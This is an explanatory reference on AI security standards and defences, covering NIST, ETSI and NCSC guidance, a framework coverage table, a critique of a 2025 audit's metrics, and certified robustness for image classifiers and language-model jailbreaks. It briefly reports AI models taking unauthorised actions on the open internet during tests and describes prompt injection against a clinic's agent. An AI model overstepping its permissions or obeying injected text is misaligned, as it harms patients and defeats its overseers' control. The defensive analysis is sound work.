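NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. A profile explains how the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as knowing what equipment an organisation has, apply in a particular setting. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend computer networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first is about the security of AI systems themselves, so a reader who wants to protect a model has to pick out the relevant parts. ETSI has mapped the requirements of EN 304 223 to the profile, which should save work for companies that sell in both Europe and the United States.

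The control overlays are closer to engineering. NIST maintains a large catalogue of security controls, including least privilege (AC-6), that US federal agencies use to protect their systems. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

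For the clinic's agent, an overlay could turn AC-6 into a requirement to issue a separate credential for each letter and cancel it when the draft is finished. The engineer could then implement this control and the auditor could test it. But NIST wrote the catalogue for conventional systems, and it contains no control that stops a language model from following instructions in a document.

### Government advice on AI agents

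Government advice in 2026 concentrated on agents, which the ETSI specification hardly mentions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC summarised a longer report it had written with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The guidance recommends that agents get the minimum access they need "for the shortest time required", with temporary credentials where possible. The clinic with access to all 40,000 records would not meet this recommendation, which also adds a time limit that ETSI's provision 6 lacks.

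The NCSC also advises organisations to ask whether a task needs an agent and to begin with small, tightly bounded trials. Before deployment, they should decide who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. The NCSC considers an agent unready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. A strict reading of "understand" would rule out many current products, because nobody can fully explain why a large model chose a particular action. Containment is easier to demonstrate, since a clinic can show that its agent has no route to other patients' records without explaining anything about the model.

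In August 2026, after several AI models had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet during tests, the NCSC issued further advice to use until it publishes formal guidance. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that it called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* gives more detail:

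- Always run an agent in a sandbox that controls what it can communicate with, on the same machine and over the network.
- Add safeguards outside the model where a failure would do more harm than the organisation can accept.
- Make it easy for other organisations to tell whose agent is contacting them.
- Be able to halt the agent immediately.

A sandbox can keep an agent off the open internet, but an agent that answers e-mail must be able to send messages out, and an attacker can use the same channel. A stop button helps only after someone has noticed a problem, and the clinic's agent could send out 50 addresses before anyone finished reading one alert. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, likewise said of the incidents that relying on detection "after the fact" would not be enough.

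By the autumn, ministers were planning to make some of this compulsory. AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced on 12 October that the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI-driven attacks and loss of control (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The amendments would cover identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses. Government agencies would also develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. Many of the details were still undecided.

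The same speech relied heavily on finding and fixing flaws. Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time government bodies take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, and he wanted to use advanced AI models to find more weaknesses. This is a faster form of penetrate and patch. It gives attackers less time to exploit known weaknesses, which is worth having for old systems that nobody is going to redesign soon. ETSI's Principle 11 also requires developers to supply security updates where possible.

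The NCSC's advice of 24 November 2026 concerns the opposite problem, defending ordinary systems against attackers' agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes automated attack tools that mostly exploit default or leaked passwords and badly configured services. The NCSC recommends similarly old remedies: knowing what is exposed to the internet, closing off what doesn't need to be exposed, and limiting how fast any account can make requests.

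### The objection that standards invite box-ticking

An organisation can satisfy many of these provisions with paperwork. In Principle 2, provisions 2 and 6 directly limit how the system behaves or what it can reach, while most of the others call for assessments, records or discussions. The clinic could write a careful risk assessment, keep complete logs that nobody reads, give the agent access to all records on the grounds that it might need them, and still claim to meet most of the standard.

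Some of the paperwork does improve security, however. ETSI recommends that developers record the address of each web page they use for training and the date they collected it. If a researcher later discovers that an attacker controlled a website during March, a developer can use these records to check within minutes whether the model was trained on the poisoned pages. Without the records, the developer may never find out. ETSI also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file, for any model components they share. A buyer can recalculate the hash to check whether someone has altered the file since the developer published it.

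Whether an organisation follows a standard or only completes the paperwork depends a lot on who checks. EN 304 223 refers readers to TS 104 216 for guidance on evaluating a system against its provisions, but techUK reported in January 2026 that this guidance was still in development. The UK's code of practice for software, which the AI code supplements, comes with a self-assessment form. *AI and cybersecurity under the spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the government is also creating a certification scheme for the software code. A self-assessment can help a company find its own gaps, but it gives customers little protection against a company that exaggerates.

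Independent testing is stronger evidence if the testers are competent. CREST, a non-profit that accredits security companies, has launched a standard for firms that test generative AI. Professional Security reports that firms have to demonstrate their technical skills through independent assessment. A "yes" to ALTAI's question about penetration tests is therefore stronger evidence if the firm that ran them meets this standard. The standard covers only the tester, though, and the clinic still decides how much testing to buy.

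Periodic audits can also miss problems that a program would easily find. Suppose a hospital's agents hold 200 permissions, five of which they don't need, and an auditor examines 20 permissions at random once a year. The chance that the sample contains none of the five is about 59%. A short program could compare all 200 with an approved list every night. It would catch a permission added without approval, but not one approved by mistake, so a person still has to review the list.

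ETSI has published a specification for this kind of checking, TS 104 008. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, describes it in *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* as a framework for ongoing assessment, particularly of systems that change over time. Ongoing assessment suits AI better than a yearly certificate because a provider may replace the model behind an agent several times a year. The specification only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

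There is less evidence of adoption than of support. The 80% approval figure in the UK consultation is based on 123 self-selected respondents, and approving of a voluntary code didn't commit them to following it. In March 2026 the UK government announced online training workshops to support adoption of EN 304 223, which suggests that officials didn't expect companies to adopt it without help. Neither the consultation nor the workshops show how many organisations follow the standard, or whether those that do suffer fewer successful attacks.

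A voluntary standard can later become law. In Australia, manufacturers of internet-connected consumer devices have had to meet requirements based on an earlier ETSI standard, EN 303 645, since 4 March 2026, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. If a government did the same with EN 304 223, the choice between "shall" and "should" would start to matter in court. Superficial compliance would probably also increase at first, since companies that had ignored the standard would look for the cheapest way to comply. Regulators could limit this by starting with provisions they can test on a running system, such as the one on permissions. No one could fairly enforce "withstand adversarial AI attacks" without a stated threat model and a measurable limit.

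## How much the frameworks cover

A framework's coverage is the share of a stated list of attacks that it addresses with a usable provision. If the list contains *n* attacks and the framework addresses *k* of them, its coverage is *k*/*n*. The result depends on which attacks are on the list, how specific a provision has to be to count, and who reads the text.

Prompt injection is one of the eleven attack types in the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, but it corresponds to six entries in NIST's catalogue. A framework that doesn't cover it therefore misses one item on the first list and six on the second. A framework's coverage can also fall as lists grow. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, includes collusion between AI agents among the risks that standards should address. Adding collusion to a list of six attacks would lower the coverage of a framework that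 addresses five of them from 83% to 71%, unless it also addressed collusion.

A framework's coverage score depends even more on how detailed a principle must be to count as covering an attack. If a sentence such as "be resilient to attack" counts, any framework that contains it scores 100% on any list of attacks, even though an engineer who reads it still doesn't know what to build.

### Six attacks in five texts

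The table below is this reference's own reading of five texts. They are ALTAI, which turns the EU guidelines into questions; NIST's risk management framework; NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), CISA being the NCSC's US counterpart; the ETSI standard, with the provision numbers of its 2025 specification; and Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The marks follow this rule:

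- **Explicit:** a provision that asks somebody to act names the attack, or the weakness it exploits, in any wording.
- **Implied:** such a provision names a measure or a wider class of attack that would include this one, or relies on a description elsewhere in the text that names it.
- **Absent:** the text has only a general demand for security, or nothing.

A mention in an introduction doesn't count, because it asks nobody to do anything.

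| Attack | EU guidelines (ALTAI) | NIST framework | NCSC and CISA | ETSI | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Explicit: requirement 2, question on exposure to attack | Implied: Measure 2.7, read with section 3.3 | Explicit: "Monitor your system's inputs" | Explicit: 5.1.2-2 | Explicit: 15(5) |
| Data poisoning | Explicit: same question | Implied: same provisions | Explicit: "Protect your model continuously" | Explicit: 5.1.3-1, 5.2.4-2 | Explicit: 15(5) |
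| Data or model extraction | Explicit: same question | Implied: same provisions | Explicit: "Protect your model continuously" | Explicit: 5.2.2-2, 5.2.5-4 | Explicit: 15(5) |
| Supply-chain compromise | Implied: requirement 7, reports from suppliers | Explicit: Govern 6 | Explicit: "Secure your supply chain" | Explicit: 5.2.3-1 to 5.2.3-3 | Explicit: 15(5), pre-trained components |
| Prompt injection | Absent | Absent | Implied: "Monitor your system's inputs" | Implied: 5.1.2-2 | Implied: 15(5) |
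| Excessive agent permissions | Absent | Absent | Explicit: "Design your system for security", on actions | Explicit: 5.1.2-6 | Absent |

No column has an explicit mark for prompt injection. The NCSC and CISA text and the ETSI text both name it in their introductions but not in their provisions. ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack is broad enough to include prompt injection, since it covers any specially crafted input that causes errors or unintended outcomes.

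Several marks are close calls. NIST names adversarial examples, data poisoning and theft where it describes security, and separately, in Measure 2.7, asks organisations to evaluate and document security. A reader who counted the description as part of the provision would give NIST four explicit marks instead of one. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the think tank IAPS, lists this kind of difficulty as a limitation of frameworks like NIST's, because users can find it hard to evaluate which threats the frameworks cover. ALTAI's mark for supply chains is generous, since it rests on a question about whether suppliers and others can report vulnerabilities. Article 15 refers to "confidentiality attacks", which a stricter reader might consider a broader class than extraction.

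The scores show how much depends on the rule:

| Text | Explicit marks only | Explicit and implied | General demands also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 100% |
| NIST framework | 1 of 6 (17%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 100% |
| NCSC and CISA | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 100% |
| ETSI | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 100% |
| Article 15 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 100% |

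NIST's framework scores from 17% to 100%, depending on how strict the scoring rule is. Unsurprisingly, the two texts written specifically for AI security score highest under both of the stricter rules. They are also the only ones that explicitly address what an AI system may do to other systems.

The NIST, NCSC and CISA, and ETSI frameworks all get an explicit mark for supply chains, but they also differ greatly in detail. NIST's Govern 6 calls for policies on the risks of third-party software and data. NCSC and CISA tell developers to treat outside models as untrusted code, and to scan and isolate them when importing them, because loading a model file could let an attacker run programs on the developers' computers. ETSI requires developers and operators to repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use, and requires operators who choose a poorly documented model to justify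 the choice in writing.

### The 2025 audit

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) instead looks for faults in the recommendations of NIST's framework, ALTAI and the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It assesses how well these texts protect AI systems when organisations use them as security guidance, though it acknowledges that ALTAI and the ICO toolkit had other purposes.

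The team adapted a method that Stevens and colleagues had used in 2020 to find 148 issues in three US digital security standards. It worked as follows:

1. Five researchers separately read each text line by line and recorded every "security concern", meaning a recommendation that could weaken security if someone followed it as written.
2. They compared their findings and dropped any concern on which they couldn't reach a consensus.
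3. They gave each remaining concern a root cause, a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4.
4. Four outside experts judged a sample of the concerns as confirmed, plausible or rejected. A concern in the sample needed the support of at least three experts.

One concern was that the ICO toolkit suggests mapping how data flow through a system but doesn't require it. Another was that NIST uses the phrase "acceptable limits" without defining it. The researchers agreed closely, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.84 to 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

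The audit then calculates four measures. Each concern has a risk score, which is its probability multiplied by its severity, so a "likely" (4) and "critical" (3) concern scores 12 out of a possible 20. If *N* is the number of concerns in a text, *n*_c the number with root cause *c*, *R*_c their combined risk score and *R* the combined score of all concerns, the measures are:

- Risk Severity Index: *R*/*N*, the average risk score
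- Root Cause Vulnerability Score: *R*_c/*R*, the share of the total risk that comes from one cause
- Attack Vector Potential Index: Σ (*n*_c/*N*) × (*R*_c/*R*), added up over the causes
- Compliance-Security Gap Percentage: the number of concerns rated high or extremely high, divided by *N*

| | NIST | ALTAI | ICO toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 78 | 28 | 30 |
| Rated high or extremely high | 49 | 17 | 19 |
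| Risk Severity Index | 10.54 | 9.21 | 10.10 |
| Average Root Cause Vulnerability Score | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Gap percentage, as published | 69.23% | 75.00% | 80.00% |
| Gap percentage, recalculated from the counts | 62.8% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Three of the paper's conclusions do not follow from the figures: that NIST leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, that ALTAI is the most exposed to attack, and that the ICO toolkit has the largest gap between compliance and security.

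The gap percentage is the share of concerns that the researchers rated as serious. It excludes risks that a framework addresses, so it doesn't measure the proportion of risks that remain unaddressed. The published percentages also don't match the paper's counts. Recalculating them from those counts puts the three texts within three percentage points of each other and moves ALTAI from the middle score to the lowest. A later passage gives NIST's gap as 56.41%.

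The average root-cause score depends only on the number of causes, so it gives no information about security. Each cause's score is its share of the total, so the scores add up to 1 and their average is 1 divided by the number of causes. ALTAI averages 0.33 because its concerns had three causes, and the other two frameworks average 0.25 because theirs had four. The paper interprets ALTAI's higher average as a sign that its weaknesses are concentrated in under-defined processes.

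The Attack Vector Potential Index measures how concentrated a framework's concerns are among their causes, not how exposed the framework is to attack. Of the 28 concerns in ALTAI, 19 came from under-defined processes, five from ambiguous wording and four from weak data protection. Squaring each cause's share of the total and adding the results gives 0.51, the published score. By this formula, a framework with one flaw would score 1, the worst possible result, while one with 400 equally risky flaws spread evenly over four causes would score 0.25.

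The paper's discussion also gives root-cause scores of 8.50 and 5.79 and an attack index of 4.23, although neither measure can exceed 1. One of the paper's tables swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI.

The counts would be hard to compare even if the arithmetic were correct, because a longer text gives readers more to criticise. A short, vague framework could produce very few concerns. The experts reviewed only some of the concerns, mostly the more serious ones, in sessions that averaged about 65 minutes. One of the four "industry experts" worked in academia. The team acknowledges that it may have missed concerns, that its risk ratings are subjective and that it assessed each standard without considering other protections an organisation might have.

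The audit also doesn't connect the wording of a framework to a breach. It illustrates faults in NIST's framework with incidents that all happened before NIST published it in 2023, including a 2015 data theft from the insurer Anthem and a 2017 leak at the internet company Cloudflare. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) likewise reports that hardly any security metrics have a solid theoretical basis or evidence for their claimed correlation.

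The counts by cause are more useful because they don't depend on the faulty formulas. Of the 136 concerns, 60 (44%) came from under-defined processes, where a text calls for an action but omits the instructions people need to do it securely. The high agreement scores apply only to whether a concern was present. The researchers settled its cause through discussion. The count is reasonable evidence that these frameworks are vague, but it isn't evidence that the vagueness has led to breaches.

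### An industry review and a 2026 comparison

Security practitioners have reached a similar view without a scoring system. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project whose contributors include staff of Google, Amazon, IBM and Cisco. It reviews the frameworks that a company's security staff might use:

| Framework | What it offers | What CoSAI finds missing |
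|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI framework and its generative AI extension | A systematic way to identify and govern risks | Practical ways to reduce them |
| CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model | Advice on controlling access to systems | Any recommendations on integrating AI |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of more than 80 attack techniques | Defensive countermeasures |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLMs | Advice that developers can use immediately, including on prompt injection and excessive agency | AI other than language models, and links to company-wide risk management |
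| AWS scoping matrix | A way to divide security duties between provider and customer | Technical detail |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A catalogue of more than 1,000 risks | Guidance for defenders |

The MIT repository names many risks but offers very few usable provisions, so its score would depend heavily on which of the two was counted. NIST's score in the comparison above depends on whether its extension is treated as part of the framework. CoSAI credits the extension with addressing prompt injection, so including it would change one of NIST's "absent" marks.

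An early draft by CoSAI lists five recurring gaps in the frameworks, which concern AI-specific threat models, detailed steps for responding to incidents, links between frameworks, supply chain weaknesses, and ways to tell when a model's behaviour has drifted from normal. The final paper adds that security teams lose time reconciling frameworks that use different terms for overlapping subjects, and calls for the existing frameworks to converge.

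These are experienced people's judgements, but the paper gives no rule by which others could check them. At least one is too strong, because ATLAS does publish a list of mitigations, which ETSI cites in its 2025 specification. A fair complaint would be about how detailed those mitigations are. Some contributors also work for companies that sell security products, which the paper says enterprises urgently need. That is a reason to treat the claim of urgency with caution, but not to dismiss the gaps, several of which match the audit's findings.

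*Beyond STRIDE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage against a clearer list. It divides the technical parts of the EU AI Act into 100 obligations and checks how many a design method would satisfy. STRIDE, a common method that sorts threats into six kinds, such as tampering and information disclosure, produced 27 requirements and covered 24% of the obligations. The team's own combination of eight methods produced 103 requirements and covered 98%.

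The difference is less dramatic than it looks. STRIDE is a method for finding security threats, so it scored zero on the Act's transparency and human oversight obligations. It would presumably have done much better if measured only against security obligations. Lee and colleagues also designed the winning method. They report that outside evaluators agreed 92.2% of the time, but those evaluators were assessing three deployed models, so their agreement doesn't confirm the mapping to the Act.

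Using a safety engineering method called STPA, they also found cases in which an agent does harm through actions it has full permission to take. STRIDE missed these cases because it is designed to identify threats from attackers. At the clinic, an agent with only the access it needs could still send a patient's results to the wrong doctor. Narrower permissions might limit such a mistake, but a list of attacks wouldn't include it.

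### Naming an attack and reducing it

A provision can name an attack but do little to prevent it. For example, ETSI's provision 5.2.4-2 explicitly addresses poisoned public data by requiring records of where the data came from. ETSI expects that developers will usually discover poisoning after training, if at all. To keep poisoned data out, developers have to rely on other provisions, such as the one on checking and cleaning data.

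More detail doesn't guarantee more protection either. CoSAI uses "implement gradient masking" as an example of the technical instructions that high-level frameworks leave out. Gradient masking hides the gradient from an attacker, and the seven defences that Athalye and colleagues wholly or partly broke all relied on it. A framework that required gradient masking would earn an explicit mark for altered inputs, and an auditor could easily check for it, but developers who complied would install a kind of defence with a poor record.

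A framework can also help against an attack it doesn't name, which a count of named attacks would miss. NCSC and CISA advise developers to restrict which actions an AI component can trigger, such as changing files or sending output to other systems. The advice doesn't mention prompt injection, but a clinic that followed it strictly could give its agent access to one patient's record at a time, and a malicious letter could then do far less damage. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, published decades before attacks on language models, supports the same design.

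This supports the case for guiding principles, but only for principles that somebody has turned into a control. The framework's coverage score would be the same for a clinic that read the same advice loosely and let its agent open all 40,000 records.

Coverage also gives every attack equal weight. Suppose the clinic expects 70% of its losses to come from prompt injection and excessive permissions, and 30% from the other four attacks. ALTAI explicitly names three of the six attacks, for a score of 50%, but those three can account for at most 30% of the expected losses. A company that sells access to a valuable model and runs no agents might have the opposite pattern, and ALTAI would suit it better. Both the clinic's weights and the assumption that all six attacks matter equally are guesses.

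According to *AI Security Priorities*, a security standard must specify which components need protection, what threats they face and how much protection is enough for each one in its setting. A coverage table covers only the threats.

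## Models with guarantees against a whole class of attacks

A mathematical proof is the strongest form of defence by principle because it can cover attacks nobody has thought of, as long as they belong to a class the designer has defined exactly, whereas a framework can only list attacks somebody has already described. For an image classifier, the class might be every way of altering a picture by less than a certain amount. Even an attacker who has read the proof and knows everything about the model can't succeed with a change that small. Designing the attack after seeing the defence, which helped Nasr and colleagues break so many defences, therefore gives the attacker no advantage within the class.

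### Adversarial training

Adversarial training offers no such proof, but it has the best record among defences that researchers can only test. Instead of the average penalty on the original examples, it minimises the average penalty on the most damaging version of each one:

(1/*n*) Σ max *l*(*h*(*x*ᵢ + *c*), *y*ᵢ)

The maximum is over every change *c* in the allowed class. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a common class in which no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Nobody can calculate the exact maximum for a large model, so the training program searches for a damaging change in ten steps. Each step moves every pixel value by 2 in the direction that increases the model's error, then pulls back any value that has moved by more than 8. The model then learns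 from the altered image. This search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

The search can miss the worst change in testing as well as in training. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a tester can say only that a particular attack found nothing. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. One model on the list scored 75.28% against AutoAttack but 73.10% against a stronger attack, and another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) still calls the first model the most robust, at 75.28%.

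These corrections are modest compared with the collapses described earlier. The model by Madry and colleagues classified 47% of images correctly under attack in 2018, and RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%. Adversarial training has withstood later attacks fairly well, but its users can't know whether the next one will lower accuracy by two percentage points or by twenty.

### Randomized smoothing step by step

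Cohen and colleagues obtain a proof by changing how a classifier is used, whatever its internal design. Their method, randomized smoothing, has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on images with random noise added, so that it learns to cope with noise.
2. Make many copies of a new image and add different noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. Classify every copy.
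4. Answer with the category that wins the most copies, or give no answer if its lead is too small to be reliable.
5. Estimate *p*A, the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning category, and *p*B, the probability that it gets the runner-up, and use them to calculate the certified radius *R*.

The formula for the radius is:

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For a probability of 0.9 it is about 1.28, and for 0.1 it is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

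The radius limits the L2 size of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with full brightness counted as 1. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change one value by 163 brightness steps, 100 values by 16 steps each or 1,000 values by 5 steps each. The smoothed classifier will give the same answer for any of these changes, however the attacker chooses them.

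A certified answer may still be wrong. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate only guarantees that it will keep making that mistake. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues work out the worst effect this move could have on any classifier with the same *p*A and *p*B. In the example, a change of size 0.3 could lower the winner's share from 90% to 75% at worst, and the share can't reach 50% until the change reaches 0.64. They also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

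Developers can't measure the probabilities exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies of each image to guess the most likely answer and another 100,000 to estimate its probability, and accepted up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then declined to answer for 12% of ordinary images. The guarantee rules out a different answer, but an attacker can still push an image towards a tie so that the classifier gives no answer.

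More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5, with a model that was 67% accurate on ordinary images. At radius 3.0 they certified 12%, with a model that was 44% accurate on ordinary images.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the random error and the thousands of copies by limiting how fast the model's output can change as its input changes. Suppose a two-category model switches its answer when its score crosses zero, and the score can move by at most 1 for each unit of change in the input. An image with a score of 0.3 is then safe from any change smaller than 0.3.

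The limits of a model's layers multiply. If each of 32 layers could stretch a change by a factor of 1.2, the limit for the whole model would be about 340, and the radius in the example would shrink from 0.3 to less than 0.001. Hu and colleagues designed every layer to have a limit of 1, so the product is also 1.

### The best results on images

Most comparisons use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table still had no entry newer than 2024. Its top model came from Bartoldson and colleagues, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first, but a better model may exist outside RobustBench's ranking. For certified accuracy, the table below includes LipNeXt and HyCAS, a noise-based method from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026).

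| Model | Largest change allowed | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 8/255 for each value | 94.78% | 0.0% | Tested |
| Top model on RobustBench | 8/255 for each value | 93.68% | 73.71% | Tested |
| Verified model from 2020 | 8/255 for each value | 44.73% | 32.24% | Proven |
| LipNeXt | L2 size 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% | Proven |
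| LipNeXt | L2 size 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% | Proven |
| HyCAS | L2 size 0.75 | 85.4% | 44.3% | Proven, with a small chance of error |

LipNeXt's 81.7% is higher than the 73.71% of the top tested model, but it covers a much smaller class of attacks. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a change with an L2 size of about 1.74, roughly 12 times the 36/255 that LipNeXt's figure covers. A change of 36/255 spread evenly across the image is less than one brightness step per value.

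The verified model from 2020 allows a fairer comparison because it was evaluated against the same class of attacks as the top tested model. Its proven accuracy is 32.24%, and it scored 32.64% in tests, so a new attack in that class could lower the tested score by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the model gets most ordinary images wrong, which few buyers would accept. Progress on such models is slow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.37 percentage points over the best earlier certified results for a common type of network.

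Certified models do much worse on ImageNet. LipNeXt has 57.0% accuracy on ordinary images and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, has 41.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues used smoothing in 2019 to reach 37% certified accuracy at that radius, with 57% ordinary accuracy. Smoothing still gives the stronger result at a radius of 1, but it takes far more computation per image and has a small chance of producing a false certificate. Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% chance too high for security-critical uses.

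The methods differ in how much computation they need and when they need it. Training the top tested model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million artificial images, but the model runs at ordinary speed. LipNeXt's largest ImageNet version has two billion parameters, and one pass through the training data takes about 18 minutes on a machine with eight H100 chips. Smoothing requires a lot of computation each time it certifies an image. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a certified method that is 9 to 12 times faster than those that first clean the noisy copies with an image-generating model, although the slower methods remain more accurate on ImageNet.

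More computing power won't close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that today's methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images, a billion times what their best model used. 25,000 leading chips would take roughly 3,000 years to do that many.

Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the size of the loss depends on which model they are compared with. The top model on RobustBench is 1.1 points less accurate than the undefended model on the same list. Bunzel compares robust models with the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which is 99.5% accurate, and finds an average loss of 12.0 points across 98 models and 5.9 points for the ten most robust. The average loss is 7.6 points when the comparison is with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

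This affects whether a company should use such a model. If all errors are equally bad and every attack fools an ordinary model, as Raff and colleagues assume, the top robust model makes fewer errors than RobustBench's undefended model once attacks exceed about 1.5% of inputs. It makes fewer errors than the 99.5% classifier only once attacks exceed about 7.3%.

### Guarantees for language models

Guarantees are harder to give for text because a small change can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two sentences with no words in common can make the same request. SmoothLLM, which *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) calls the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, adapts the idea of noisy copies by making several copies of a prompt, randomly changing some characters in each and following the majority of the model's responses.

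According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the certificate applies only if the attacker's text is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever *k* or more of its characters change. If SmoothLLM uses 11 altered copies of the prompt and each has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, a majority defeat it about 99% of the time. With a 40% chance, a majority do so only about 25% of the time.

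The assumption is reasonable for attacks that rely on an exact string of odd characters. It is much less plausible for a persuasive request in plain English, which a model can still understand after a few typing errors. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* reports that the strict assumption rarely holds in practice, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It proposes a certificate that allows for a small chance that the attack survives, based on measurements of known attacks. This certificate is more realistic, but a developer who relies on it still has to assume that the next attack will behave like earlier ones.

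Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, instead assume an attacker can change only a limited number of pieces of text. Their method keeps the fixed parts of a prompt, randomly deletes pieces of the rest and combines the answers to many such versions. If each version keeps 20 words of a 100-word message, about 32% of the versions contain no changed words when the attacker has changed five. When the attacker has changed 20, the share falls below 1%, which leaves almost nothing to base a guarantee on.

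In tests on the model Llama-3, the success rate of attacks that use the model's gradients fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and utility was 94.1%. These results are separate from the proof, which covers only a limited number of changes to a given text. An attacker who writes the whole message has no reason to stay within that limit. No certificate described here covers a freely worded prompt injection.

### Differential privacy

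Differential privacy protects training data instead of a model's answers. Lecuyer and colleagues borrowed its mathematics for the first smoothing guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues later improved. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and *M* a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model. *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*:

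P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ allows for rare exceptions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than e (about 2.72) times as likely with a person's record as without it.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. It adds random noise to the true count, chosen so that a result becomes less likely by a factor of e for each step of 1 away from that count. One patient can change the true count by at most 1, so that patient can change the probability of any published number by at most a factor of e.

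An attacker may already suspect that a patient, Anna, is in the data. The published result can multiply the odds that she is by at most 2.72, so a suspicion of 50% can rise to no more than 73%, and one of 10% to no more than 23%. This holds even if the attacker knows every other patient's record and has unlimited computing power, because the definition compares datasets that are identical except for Anna. Papernot contrasts such worst-case guarantees with defences that depend on hiding something from the attacker.

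He also describes PATE, a way to apply the idea to models. Developers split the sensitive records into separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote on each new input. Anna's record is in only one part, so it can change only one vote, and adding noise to the vote count can hide that change.

The protection weakens with repeated use. Ten results with ε = 1 can add up to ε = 10, which could raise a suspicion of 50% above 99.99%. Noise also reduces accuracy, especially for small groups. An error of 2 hardly matters in a count of 120, but makes a count of 3 nearly useless. And some harmful conclusions don't depend on Anna's record. If the hospital's figures show that most smokers over 70 have the disease, anyone who knows that Anna is a 75-year-old smoker can infer that she probably has it too.

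### Attacks outside the class

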